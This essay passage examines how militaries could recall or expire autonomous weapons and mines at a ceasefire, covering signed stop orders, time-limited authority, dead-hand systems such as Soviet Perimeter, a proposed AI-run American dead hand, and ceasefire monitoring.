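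Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile veers off course. Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a similar system for missiles in service in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accident or an unauthorised launch. Frankel found that the US government had deployed nothing that could do this to a missile in flight, and he could not find any official study of the idea.

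In Frankel's design, radar or satellites detect a launch and alert a control centre. If nobody authorised the launch, the centre sends a coded destruct signal by satellite while the missile is still in space. A 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be powerful enough. The centre also tells the target country where the missile is, so that the country can watch it being destroyed.

Disarming the warhead by radio would be cheaper, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion might not convince it either, because the attacker could stage one without destroying the warhead. Frankel therefore considered detonating the warhead itself at very low power, far above the Earth, where X-ray detectors in orbit could confirm that it was gone. A cruise missile could disarm itself, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, and climb so that it was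 easier to see.

Opponents feared that an enemy would use the mechanism. Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, said that any recall or self-destruct device would give enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon. Frankel took this seriously and answered it in three ways:

- The enemy could not guess the code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, the enemy's chance of hitting on the right one would be about 1 in 43 million.
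- Splitting each code among several centres would make it harder to steal. The designers could require, say, any three of five pieces, so that losing one piece would not make the code useless.
- Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre could send a "disable code" that permanently switched off the destruct mechanism.

The disable code works well for a nuclear missile, which needs protection for only half an hour, but it would work badly for autonomous weapons in a long war. An army that switched off recall when the fighting began would have no way to stop the weapons when the fighting ended.

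In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the proposal and reported that American missiles still had no such link. They argue that engineers can now secure a one-way radio channel far better than when the Air Force rejected the idea. Better security helps against an enemy who listens in or guesses, but much less against people with inside knowledge, who were Power's worry. They also concede that their scheme assumes nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

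Another danger is that leaders might launch more readily if they believed they could change their minds. Frankel pointed out that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check whether a warning was real, which would make a threat to launch on warning more believable. Frankel thought it unrealistic that a president would take that risk with missiles. But the Air Force wanted the bomber rule so that it could launch early, and a commander with recallable drones might do the same. If the recall then failed, the drones would carry out an attack that the commander would otherwise never have started.

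### What a stop message needs

Militaries have been more willing to put an abort function in drones than in nuclear missiles, because losing one drone to a forged signal matters far less than losing a missile. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles an area until it attacks. The makers of the well-known American Switchblade and Israeli Harop advertise that an operator can break off an attack during the final approach and send the weapon back to circling.

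These functions require a link to the operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists coping with a lost link as one of two broad uses of AI in the last stage of an attack, so the weapons with the most freedom to choose targets may be the hardest to reach when a ceasefire begins.

To stop a weapon by message, an army needs a communications link to it, a way to verify who sent the message, protection against replayed messages, and a rule for what the weapon does if it receives no message.

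The link only has to work in one direction, so a weapon can receive a stop order without giving away its position. The link can also be slow if one message can stop many weapons. Satellite-navigation signals carry about 50 bits a second, which Allen and Levin consider more than enough to abort a missile. At that speed, a single signed order of 1,000 bits addressed to a million drones would take 20 seconds to send, while sending each drone a separate 32-bit code would take more than a week.

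Many drones can't check who is giving them orders. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) points out that MAVLink, a widely used way of sending commands to drones, has no built-in encryption or check on the sender. Military radios encrypt their signals, but this doesn't help if the enemy captures a control station and uses it to give orders.

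Rebolo and colleagues built a prototype to deal with both problems. A central authority certifies the identity of every control station and vehicle. A tactical commander then signs a credential specifying which station may command which vehicle, what it may order, and until when. The commander can revoke the credential if the enemy captures the station. The researchers tested the prototype over Wi-Fi and over army radios. Messages took roughly a hundred times as long over the radios, but few were lost. That delay would matter far less for a stop order than for steering a vehicle in real time.

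Digital signatures suit stop orders well. The headquarters signs each order with a private key that never leaves the building, and each weapon carries only the public key needed to check the signature. An enemy who takes apart a captured drone can use its key to recognise genuine orders, but can't forge them with it.

Even a genuine order is dangerous if an enemy can record it and play it back. Suppose an army orders its drones to stop for a local truce in March. If the order has no date, the other side could broadcast the recording during an offensive in June. To prevent this, every message in Rebolo and colleagues' prototype carries a timestamp, and the vehicle discards duplicates and anything outside a 400-millisecond window.

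That is sensible for steering commands but too strict for a stop order, because a drone that switches on its receiver three hours into a ceasefire still has to obey. Headquarters could keep resending the order with a new timestamp, or the order could specify when and where it applies and carry a serial number, so that the weapon would ignore it in a later campaign. Either way, the weapon needs a reliable clock, and Rebolo and colleagues list tampering with clocks among the attacks they expect.

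What a weapon does by default when it receives no orders matters most when everything else has failed. A ballistic missile continues, whereas a bomber under the "Fail Safe" rule turned back. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it could not receive orders at any point in its flight.

Designers also have to decide what "stop" means, since a small drone with a warhead and a nearly flat battery can't always fly home. It might disarm itself and land, crash somewhere empty, or blow itself up. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (Musandu, 2014), one of the few papers to consider how to neutralise autonomous weapons when hostilities cease, shows how easily such rules can conflict. One rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move, another destroys it, and a third cancels any pending action when two rules apply at once. Read literally, these rules would leave a broken-down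 weapon armed, because it would trigger the first two and the third would cancel both actions. It would be safer to let any rule that stops the weapon override the rest.

### Mines and the one-hour rule

Mines have outlasted wars for well over a century, and the law on them is the oldest attempt to make weapons expire. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers naval mines that explode on contact. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, bans laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

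The hour starts when the person loses control of the mine, so a ship could keep a drifting mine under control all day without breaking the rule. This is more flexible than a fixed lifetime because it limits only the time the weapon spends outside anyone's control.

The convention is weaker on anchored mines, the kind likely to remain after a war. States must do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time and to remove them when the war ends. States that didn't yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also applies only if every country in the war has joined it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since and doesn't cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. The article concludes that the convention has still influenced customary law.

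The most precise standard for land mines is in Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. It applies to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to those laid by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. At least 90 per cent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

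| Time after an army lays 10,000 mines | Mines that may still be live |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Up to 1,000 |
| 120 days | Up to 10 |

If a ceasefire began on the 31st day, up to 1,000 mines could still threaten people, and most of them might stay dangerous for another three months.

Armies may also fall short of the standard in the field. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines that American forces had scattered in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. Their batteries may have died, so they may no longer have worked, but clearance teams and farmers can't tell a dead mine from a live one by looking at it.

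Most mines in the ground have no such timer. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, an annual report by campaigners against the weapon, counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That is about 10 per cent more than the 6,279 that Landmine Monitor (2025) recorded for 2024. The totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm from mines alone, but they also leave out unreported casualties. At least 1,955 of the 2025 casualties died, and 84 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) ("Dark year for mine clearance").

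Mines continued to cause casualties in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's regime fell at the end of 2024. As people began returning to their homes, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602 in 2025. A *Landmine Monitor* co-author called it "a post-war crisis". No new government could have deactivated these mines remotely. Croatia's war ended in 1995, but the country has only now become free of mines, after nearly 30 years of clearance.

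The number of mines may soon grow much faster than anyone can remove them. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the threat to their security. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Poland plans to acquire nearly 15 million. That is about 130 times the 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. If Poland laid all 15 million and every one met the standard in Amended Protocol II, up to 1.5 million could still be live after 30 days. After 120 days, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could leave 15,000 live.

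### Authority that runs out

A fixed lifetime is hard to choose. A mine that lasts 30 days may expire in the middle of a battle or outlive a war by four weeks. Time-limited authority avoids much of this problem by giving a weapon permission to attack that lapses unless an authenticated message renews it. Every few minutes, headquarters might broadcast a signed message that allows attacks until a stated time. The weapon can fight for months while the messages keep arriving, but if they stop, it must hold its fire once the last permission runs out. The Hague rule on drifting mines works in much the same way, except that it depends on the minelayer's control instead of a message.

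*5G CATS* (2026) applies the same idea to computer chips, to prevent smuggling. A chip runs only while it holds an unexpired signed "lease". It gets a new lease each time it passes a radio check, so cutting the radio link halts the chip once its lease expires. The lease replaced an earlier design in which a chip that failed the check lost its key for good, because legitimate chips also fail about one check in 1,000. If an army renewed its weapons every hour and one missed message disabled a weapon permanently, the same failure rate would disable the average weapon after about six weeks. Under the lease, a halted chip resumes when it next passes a check.

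Suppose an army has 100 autonomous weapons in the field when a ceasefire begins. The stop order reaches 70 of them at once, and 30 are out of contact. In the worst case, all 30 lost contact moments earlier, just after a renewal. The last column of the table shows the number of weapons multiplied by the hours each could keep attacking, assuming their batteries last a week.

| Time limit | Still able to attack after 2 hours | Still able to attack after 25 hours | Weapon-hours of possible attacks |
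|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 5,040 |
| 24 hours | 30 | 0 | 720 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Even with the one-hour limit, one of the 30 weapons could kill people in the first hour of the ceasefire and perhaps wreck it. Advance notice can prevent this. Once the two sides have agreed on a time, headquarters can make every new permission expire by then. A weapon can then keep attacking after the ceasefire begins only if its limit is longer than the notice. In Korea, commanders had 12 hours between the signing and the ceasefire. A weapon with a one-hour limit would have stopped in time even if it never received the order to stop. One with a 24-hour limit could have kept attacking for up to 12 hours into the armistice. In November 1918, when the notice was just under six hours, the same weapon could have continued for up to about 18 hours.

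Short limits also disarm weapons while the war is still going on. If the 30 weapons had instead lost contact at evenly spread times over the previous day, a 24-hour limit would have left all 30 armed when the ceasefire began. A one-hour limit would have left only one or two armed, because the rest would already have expired. That would make the ceasefire safer, but it would have left the owners with few working weapons if the enemy had attacked an hour earlier.

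An enemy can exploit a one-hour limit by jamming the link for an hour, then attacking while every weapon within the jammer's reach is disarmed. Misusing a recall system is harder, because the enemy has to steal or forge a signed order. The risk of jamming makes Power's objection stronger than it was for missiles, and explains why an army whose links fail every day would resist a short limit.

The army can make this harder by sending renewals over several frequencies and by satellite, or by letting one weapon pass them on to another. A jammer also has to keep transmitting, which exposes it to attack. If the limit only suspends the weapons, as the lease does in *5G CATS*, they resume when the jamming stops. A suspended weapon could still watch, report or move somewhere with better reception.

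Ideally, the time limit would be longer than the enemy can keep jamming and shorter than the notice before a ceasefire. If the enemy could jam a sector for three hours and ceasefires came with 12 hours' notice, a limit of six hours would work. Sometimes no such limit exists. An underwater vehicle might be out of contact for weeks, and few governments would wait weeks between agreeing to a ceasefire and starting it.

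The trade-off matters little for the small attack drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine. Many of them run out of power in less than an hour, so a one-hour limit would barely restrict them. The trade-off matters much more for weapons that can wait, such as armed ground robots, mines and the vehicles on what Sparrow calls a long leash.

### Who holds the keys

All these schemes assume that someone with authority survives to use the keys. Rebolo and colleagues' prototype depends entirely on the central authority, which vouches for identities, and the tactical commander, who signs the permissions. The researchers assume that both are secure. But if a government collapses, the commander may be dead, in hiding or negotiating with the winners.

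Time-limited authority has a great advantage, because the weapons stop if nobody does anything. But in the Portuguese prototype, a control station whose credential has expired can no longer give any orders, which would include an order to stop. A weapon should therefore lose its permission to attack but still accept stop orders.

It also helps to use separate keys for stopping weapons and for renewing their authority. If many people hold the stop key, at least one of them is likely to survive a collapse. Fewer people should hold the renewal key, because a general who rejected the capitulation could use a copy to keep a whole arsenal fighting.

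Frankel's rule for missiles supports a similar conclusion. If a government lets lower commanders launch weapons in a crisis, it should give commanders at the same level the power to destroy those weapons after launch. Otherwise, a colonel could order a launch that only a president could stop, and the president might be unreachable.

However, giving copies of the stop key to several offices makes it easier to steal. The best available compromise is to split the key into pieces. Suppose five offices each hold one piece and any three pieces can produce a valid order. If the enemy has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each piece, its chance of getting at least three is just under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a key kept whole in one place. Similarly, if each office has an independent 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance that too few pieces survive to stop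 the weapons is just under 1 per cent.

These figures hold only if the offices fail independently. A collapsing government may lose all five in the same week, particularly if they are all in the capital. One piece could go to an embassy or to a neutral country, although an army might fear that a foreign government would come under pressure to hand it over.

The winners could also demand the keys as a term of capitulation, which would let them stop the weapons themselves. But if the same keys could renew a weapon's authority, the winners would also acquire an arsenal. They need only the stop key to end the attacks, which is another reason to keep the stop and renewal keys separate.

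## Dead-hand systems

A dead-hand system carries out or permits retaliation when an enemy has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Loss of contact with headquarters thus becomes a reason to attack, whereas under time-limited authority it makes a weapon stop attacking. The known dead-hand systems all involve nuclear weapons. Governments set them up because they feared an enemy would kill their leaders before those leaders could order a response.

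### The logic of commitment

Suppose North is considering a nuclear strike that would destroy South's government. Success would be worth 10 to North, and retaliation would cost it 100. If *q* is the probability that South retaliates, the strike pays only if 10 is more than *q* × 100, so South can deter it by keeping *q* above 10 per cent. For a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, deterrence requires

q > G / L

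The people who made the threat may be dead when the time comes to carry it out. If they survive, they may not want to retaliate, because retaliation would not bring back South's dead and might provoke a second strike on its remaining cities. North can work this out beforehand and may conclude that *q* is close to zero.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a way to make such threats believable. A side can give up its freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Schelling called this commitment. It works only if the enemy knows about it, since an army that burns its bridge secretly loses its retreat without making its threat more believable.

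Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its limit in a book published the same year. The passage, reprinted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes an imaginary device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and could destroy all human life. Its makers bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. The device goes off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Nobody has to decide anything after the attack begins, so the Soviet Union would gain nothing by killing the president.

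Kahn opposed building a doomsday machine. He granted that it would be the most likely way to make deterrence work, but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A coding error might set it off. He did not think putting it under leaders' control would make it acceptable, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

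The inequality suggests another objection. In the example, a machine that is certain to retaliate deters North no better than officers who would do so six times out of ten, because both probabilities are far above the 10 per cent needed. The extra certainty matters only after deterrence has failed, when it guarantees the worst outcome. Real leaders may not calculate this way, and South would be in danger if North thought a first strike could cut *q* from 60 per cent to 5. That is a good reason for South to have a backup, but it doesn't have to be unstoppable.

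An unstoppable threat also makes a war harder to end. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that a threat needs a promise attached, because the enemy must believe that the punishment won't follow if it stops. In a negotiation, South could offer to keep its surviving missiles in their silos if North spared the remaining cities. Once a machine has fired them, it can no longer make that offer. Schelling also warned that destroying an enemy's government may leave nobody able to surrender. A dead-hand system is most likely to fire in that situation.

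### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, so they had Perimeter built, a system often called the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, one of the specialists who perfected it.

Most public knowledge of the system comes from Soviet insiders who talked to Western researchers after the Cold War. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, interviewed people who had designed and operated it. The journalist David Hoffman wrote its best-known history, *The Dead Hand* (2009), largely from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official whose notebooks are described in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives a more technical account in his book's chapter *The Structure and Operations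 of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Put together, their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership authorises retaliation in advance and activates the system.
2. Equipment checks whether the command post has lost contact with the leadership.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using signs such as ground shocks.
4. If all these conditions hold, duty officers in a protected bunker can launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.
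5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the missiles.
6. Missiles in silos can fire as soon as they receive the signal, even if their crews do nothing.

The Soviet Union tested the last part of this chain on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff had sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed the launch order to a command rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off for a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that command rockets could launch distant missiles by radio, but it doesn't show who would have launched the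 command rockets in a real war.

### Was it ever fully automatic?

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version. In the original plan, as Podvig's book describes it, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If the command post then received no order to stop within a set time, the rockets would launch automatically. The planners rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun.

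Testimony about what the Soviets built instead is contradictory. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a December 1992 conversation between American researchers and Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general and former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He described a system already in place that would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. When the researchers asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he replied that it was switched off and was for use only in a crisis.

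Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with sensors for ground shocks, light and radiation. His director and a senior party official approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described it as working. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the trigger "was never realized". Both records are based on written notes, so Korobushin may have been describing a design that the note-taker mistook for a working system. He may also have been exaggerating to impress an American.

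A 1985 document, excerpted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), supports Surikov. In the document, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the party's military industry department, complains that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" has not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter, which entered service that year, already worked this way. He might not have known, since Soviet secrecy was extreme, but few officials were better placed to find out.

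Hoffman also concludes that the leadership had second thoughts. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on his website, describes the result as a semi-automatic system that left the decision to three surviving duty officers in a concrete, globe-shaped bunker. The system sounds more automatic in Blair's description, where a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines do everything else. Blair and Hoffman could be describing the same officers and disagreeing about how much choice they had. If the officers had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met, their main job was to operate the equipment, though any of them could still have refused.

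Podvig has said that Perimeter never had an automatic response. His book is more cautious and says that almost no information is public. It relies heavily on Blair's earlier work, so the two accounts are not independent. It also suggests that the guaranteed-launch feature may have been intended for a hardened underground command centre. The evidence suggests that the system required people to act, at least in 1985, but it is too limited to rule out an automatic mode that leaders could have switched on.

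Even with people in the bunker, ending the war would have been difficult. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* quotes the book's description of "relatively junior duty officers" who had no communications with the outside world and no chance to negotiate. If a surviving general in Siberia had agreed to a ceasefire twenty minutes after Moscow was destroyed, the officers would not have heard about it. If a message had reached them, they would have faced Onoda's problem of deciding whether it was genuine, but with only minutes to decide.

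### False alarms and secrecy

Requiring several conditions at once reduces the risk of a false alarm, but by less than it seems. Suppose that each day of a crisis carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental loss of contact and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion (both numbers are invented). If the two faults are unrelated, they will coincide on one day in 10 million. But an earthquake or a heavy conventional bombing raid could cause both. If contact also failed in a tenth of the cases where the sensors were wrong, the two faults would coincide on one day in 100,000, 100 times as often. The sensors could also correctly detect a nuclear explosion that was an accident or came from a third country.

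The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes no sense if the aim was commitment in Schelling's sense. Yarynich came to think that secrecy defeated the system's value as a deterrent. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed people familiar with the system, said in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009) that he thought its builders wanted to restrain their own leaders. If radar showed what might be American missiles or a flock of geese, the leaders had about ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before a real attack would kill them. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, because somebody could still retaliate if the attack was real.

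Thompson's argument is the best one for a dead-hand system, and it is consistent with the system being kept secret. It applies better to the version with officers in a bunker than to a fully automatic one, which would only have moved the risk of a mistake from the leaders to the sensors. The argument also depends on leaders activating the system before the warning arrives, so a nervous government would probably leave it on throughout a crisis.

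### What Russians have said since 2025

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, answered criticism from Donald Trump by reminding him how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark was a threat and did not describe how the system works.

More specific claims appeared in September 2026, when *The Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published an investigation of a bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. They had reviewed about 2.5 million documents and calculated that contractors had bought some 20,000 tonnes of steel for the bunker. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their evidence. A Russian colonel, Y. Andreyev, wrote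 in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. A retired general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

The journalists concluded that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. Podvig agreed that the bunker exists but told The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated", and repeated that Perimeter is a backup communication system whose rockets need a human order. Khalin's statement is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account unless Russia has an automatic mode that it does not normally use. Khalin's statement is also the word of a retired officer, and "automatic" might refer only to missiles that fire without their crews.

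Russian media have repeated the stronger version. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) called Perimeter an automatic retaliation system when it reported the investigation. Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military commentator, told the state broadcaster's news site Vesti (2026) that Perimeter would set off Russia's nuclear forces if the enemy had already struck and nobody could contact the leadership. Neither statement is an official technical description, and both are weak evidence of how the system works, because Russia now benefits if its enemies believe such claims, whether or not they are true.

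### Letters to submarine commanders

Other nuclear states have prepared for the death of their leaders by giving authority to people. Blair wrote that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

Britain uses a letter. Each new prime minister writes identical instructions by hand for the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each letter stays in a safe inside another safe. According to Forces News, it is thought to give one of four instructions:

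- Retaliate.
- Do not retaliate.
- Use your own judgement.
- Put the submarine under American or Australian command, if possible.

A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the last tests is to check over several days whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting *Today*, its morning news programme. The number of days is secret, he wrote in a book preface quoted by The Independent. Arms Control Wonk (2007) relays his account of the test and adds that officials burn the old letters when a new prime minister takes over. Much of the public detail therefore comes from one historian, though a well-connected one. The British defence blog post *The bomber will always get through* (2024) suggests that the letters matter less than people assume.

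An attacker cannot know what the current letter says, so it has to guess. Suppose it considers the four instructions equally likely, and expects retaliation half the time when the letter leaves the choice to the commander or an ally. It would then put *q* at 50 per cent, five times what South needed to deter North. Britain gets this deterrent effect even if the prime minister has written "do not retaliate". Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would not have retaliated if the choice had fallen to him.

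A submarine is hard to find, so its commander can wait for days and look for evidence beyond radio silence, which is ambiguous. In 1945 Germany's main long-wave station fell silent while the country was still fighting. If Britain capitulated and an occupying army closed down the BBC, a submerged crew could mistake the end of the war for the destruction of the country. A foreign station might announce the peace, but the commander would have good reason to suspect a trick. If the prime minister's letter of last resort said "retaliate", the crew could then start a new war by launching its missiles.

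### A proposal for an American dead hand using AI

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should consider building its own dead-hand system. They pointed out that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the orders. They feared that a president might soon have too little time for a considered decision. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, select from responses decided in advance, and direct the forces.

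The name "dead hand" is slightly misleading. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, and according to Thompson it gave leaders more time. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a faster response to the attack itself, which would make the United States more dependent on its warning sensors. Such sensors failed in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Buchanan and Imbrie, in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, argue from that year's near-disasters that more automation made an accidental launch more likely.

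The proposal quickly drew criticism. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, compared it to the Soviet system, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue". The United States has less need for one than the Soviet Union thought it had, because its submarines can survive a surprise attack and retaliate days later. If the worry is that nobody would be alive to order retaliation, a clear line of succession and better radio links would help without letting software decide.

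AI has improved a great deal since 2019, which weakens objections based on the crude software of the time. A better model might well have recognised the 1983 alarm as false. But nobody can test it on a real attack by one nuclear power on another, because there has never been one, and an enemy could study how to deceive it. However accurate the model was, it would also have to stop when a government ordered it to, and if the country's leaders were dead, there might be no government left to give that order.

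In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The American nuclear policy review of that year applied this to decisions to "initiate and terminate" their use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the 2024 agreement.

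These are political promises, which later governments can abandon and outsiders can hardly check. They also leave "human control" loosely defined. A submarine commander who follows a dead prime minister's letter would meet most definitions. Officers who must launch whenever three conditions hold might meet them too, although nobody would consider whether retaliation still made sense.

### Four ways to treat silence

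A dead-hand system can be built without nuclear weapons. An army could program a drone to attack a chosen target if headquarters went silent for a day. An enemy who jammed the link, or a technician who cut a cable by mistake, could set off the attack. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, recall and expiry, and with a soldier like Onoda.

| | What silence means | Who can stop it | How an enemy could exploit it | What happens if the war ends unheard |
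|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead hand | Retaliate, or hand the decision to someone else, if the other conditions hold | The leadership while it is in contact; afterwards only the duty officers, if there are any | Disable it before attacking, or fake its trigger conditions to start a war between two other countries | It may retaliate after a ceasefire |
| Recall | Carry on attacking | Anyone with the stop key and a working link | Steal the key and stop the weapons in the middle of the war | The weapon attacks until it hits something or runs out of power |
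| Expiry | With a fixed lifetime, nothing; with renewable authority, stop | Nobody has to, because the clock does it | Wait for the time limit, or jam the renewals and then attack | Attacks end when the time runs out |
| Human holdout | The last orders still apply | A superior the soldier trusts, or the soldier | Send a false order to surrender | The soldier may fight on for decades |

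## Checking that a ceasefire is kept

An army can stop all its weapons on time and still fail to end the fighting, because the enemy also has to believe they have stopped. After a long war, neither side will take the other's word for it, so many ceasefires provide for monitors. These may be officers from the two armies, UN peacekeepers or unarmed civilians from other countries.

Before monitors can spot a violation, they need to know exactly what the ceasefire forbids, where, and from when. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a withdrawal deadline that one side reads as the date to start leaving and the other as the date to be gone. Clock times can also be ambiguous. In winter, noon in Moscow is 11 a.m. in Kyiv, so a ceasefire "at noon" could leave one army shooting for an hour after the other had stopped.

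Suppose the ceasefire line and starting time are clear, and a shell hits a farmhouse. A camera or a patrol records the explosion. Monitors examine the crater to work out what hit the house and from which direction, and if their mandate allows it, they say who fired. They report to both armies and to the governments backing the ceasefire. A joint commission, with officers from both sides, tries to settle the matter, perhaps by having the gun crew punished. It has to work quickly, or the side that was hit may shoot back the same day. As Charap and colleagues point out, a finding by a neutral monitor gives the injured side an alternative to retaliation.

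### Do monitors help peace last?

Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she used hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates the risk that a peace still holding will break down. After allowing for how decisive and deadly each war had been and how evenly matched the sides were, she found that stronger agreements led to longer peace. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions.

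Charap and colleagues report that in Fortna's cases peace almost always lasted if a demilitarised zone kept the troops at least two kilometres apart, and always broke down if the zone was only partial. After the war of 1965, some Indian and Pakistani soldiers stood less than 30 yards apart, and the two countries fought again. But all those cases predate cheap attack drones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses two kilometres in 72 seconds, and Charap and colleagues think a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider.

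In *Peace Time*, Fortna finds that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace after the wars where peace is hardest to keep. If so, her figures are more likely to understate the effect of strong agreements than to exaggerate it. This counts against the objection that only governments that already want peace sign strong agreements, so the agreements would precede lasting peace even if they did nothing.

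Other researchers are less convinced. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used the same set of wars and concluded that a well-designed agreement can't restrain a government that expects better terms from a new war. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter enlarged the set to 188 cases, going back to 1914, and found that the overall strength of an agreement made no difference, but that peace lasted longer where the agreement provided for on-site checks or surveillance from the air. The evidence for monitoring is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for strong agreements in general, although agreements tend to combine these measures, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

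There are many more ceasefires in civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 of them in 109 conflicts between 1989 and 2020. These range from a verbal promise by one side to a long written agreement. That is about 20 ceasefires per conflict, so most of them can't have ended the war. A weapon that shut down permanently at the first ceasefire would usually have stopped long before its owners wanted it to.

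### Counting violations in eastern Ukraine

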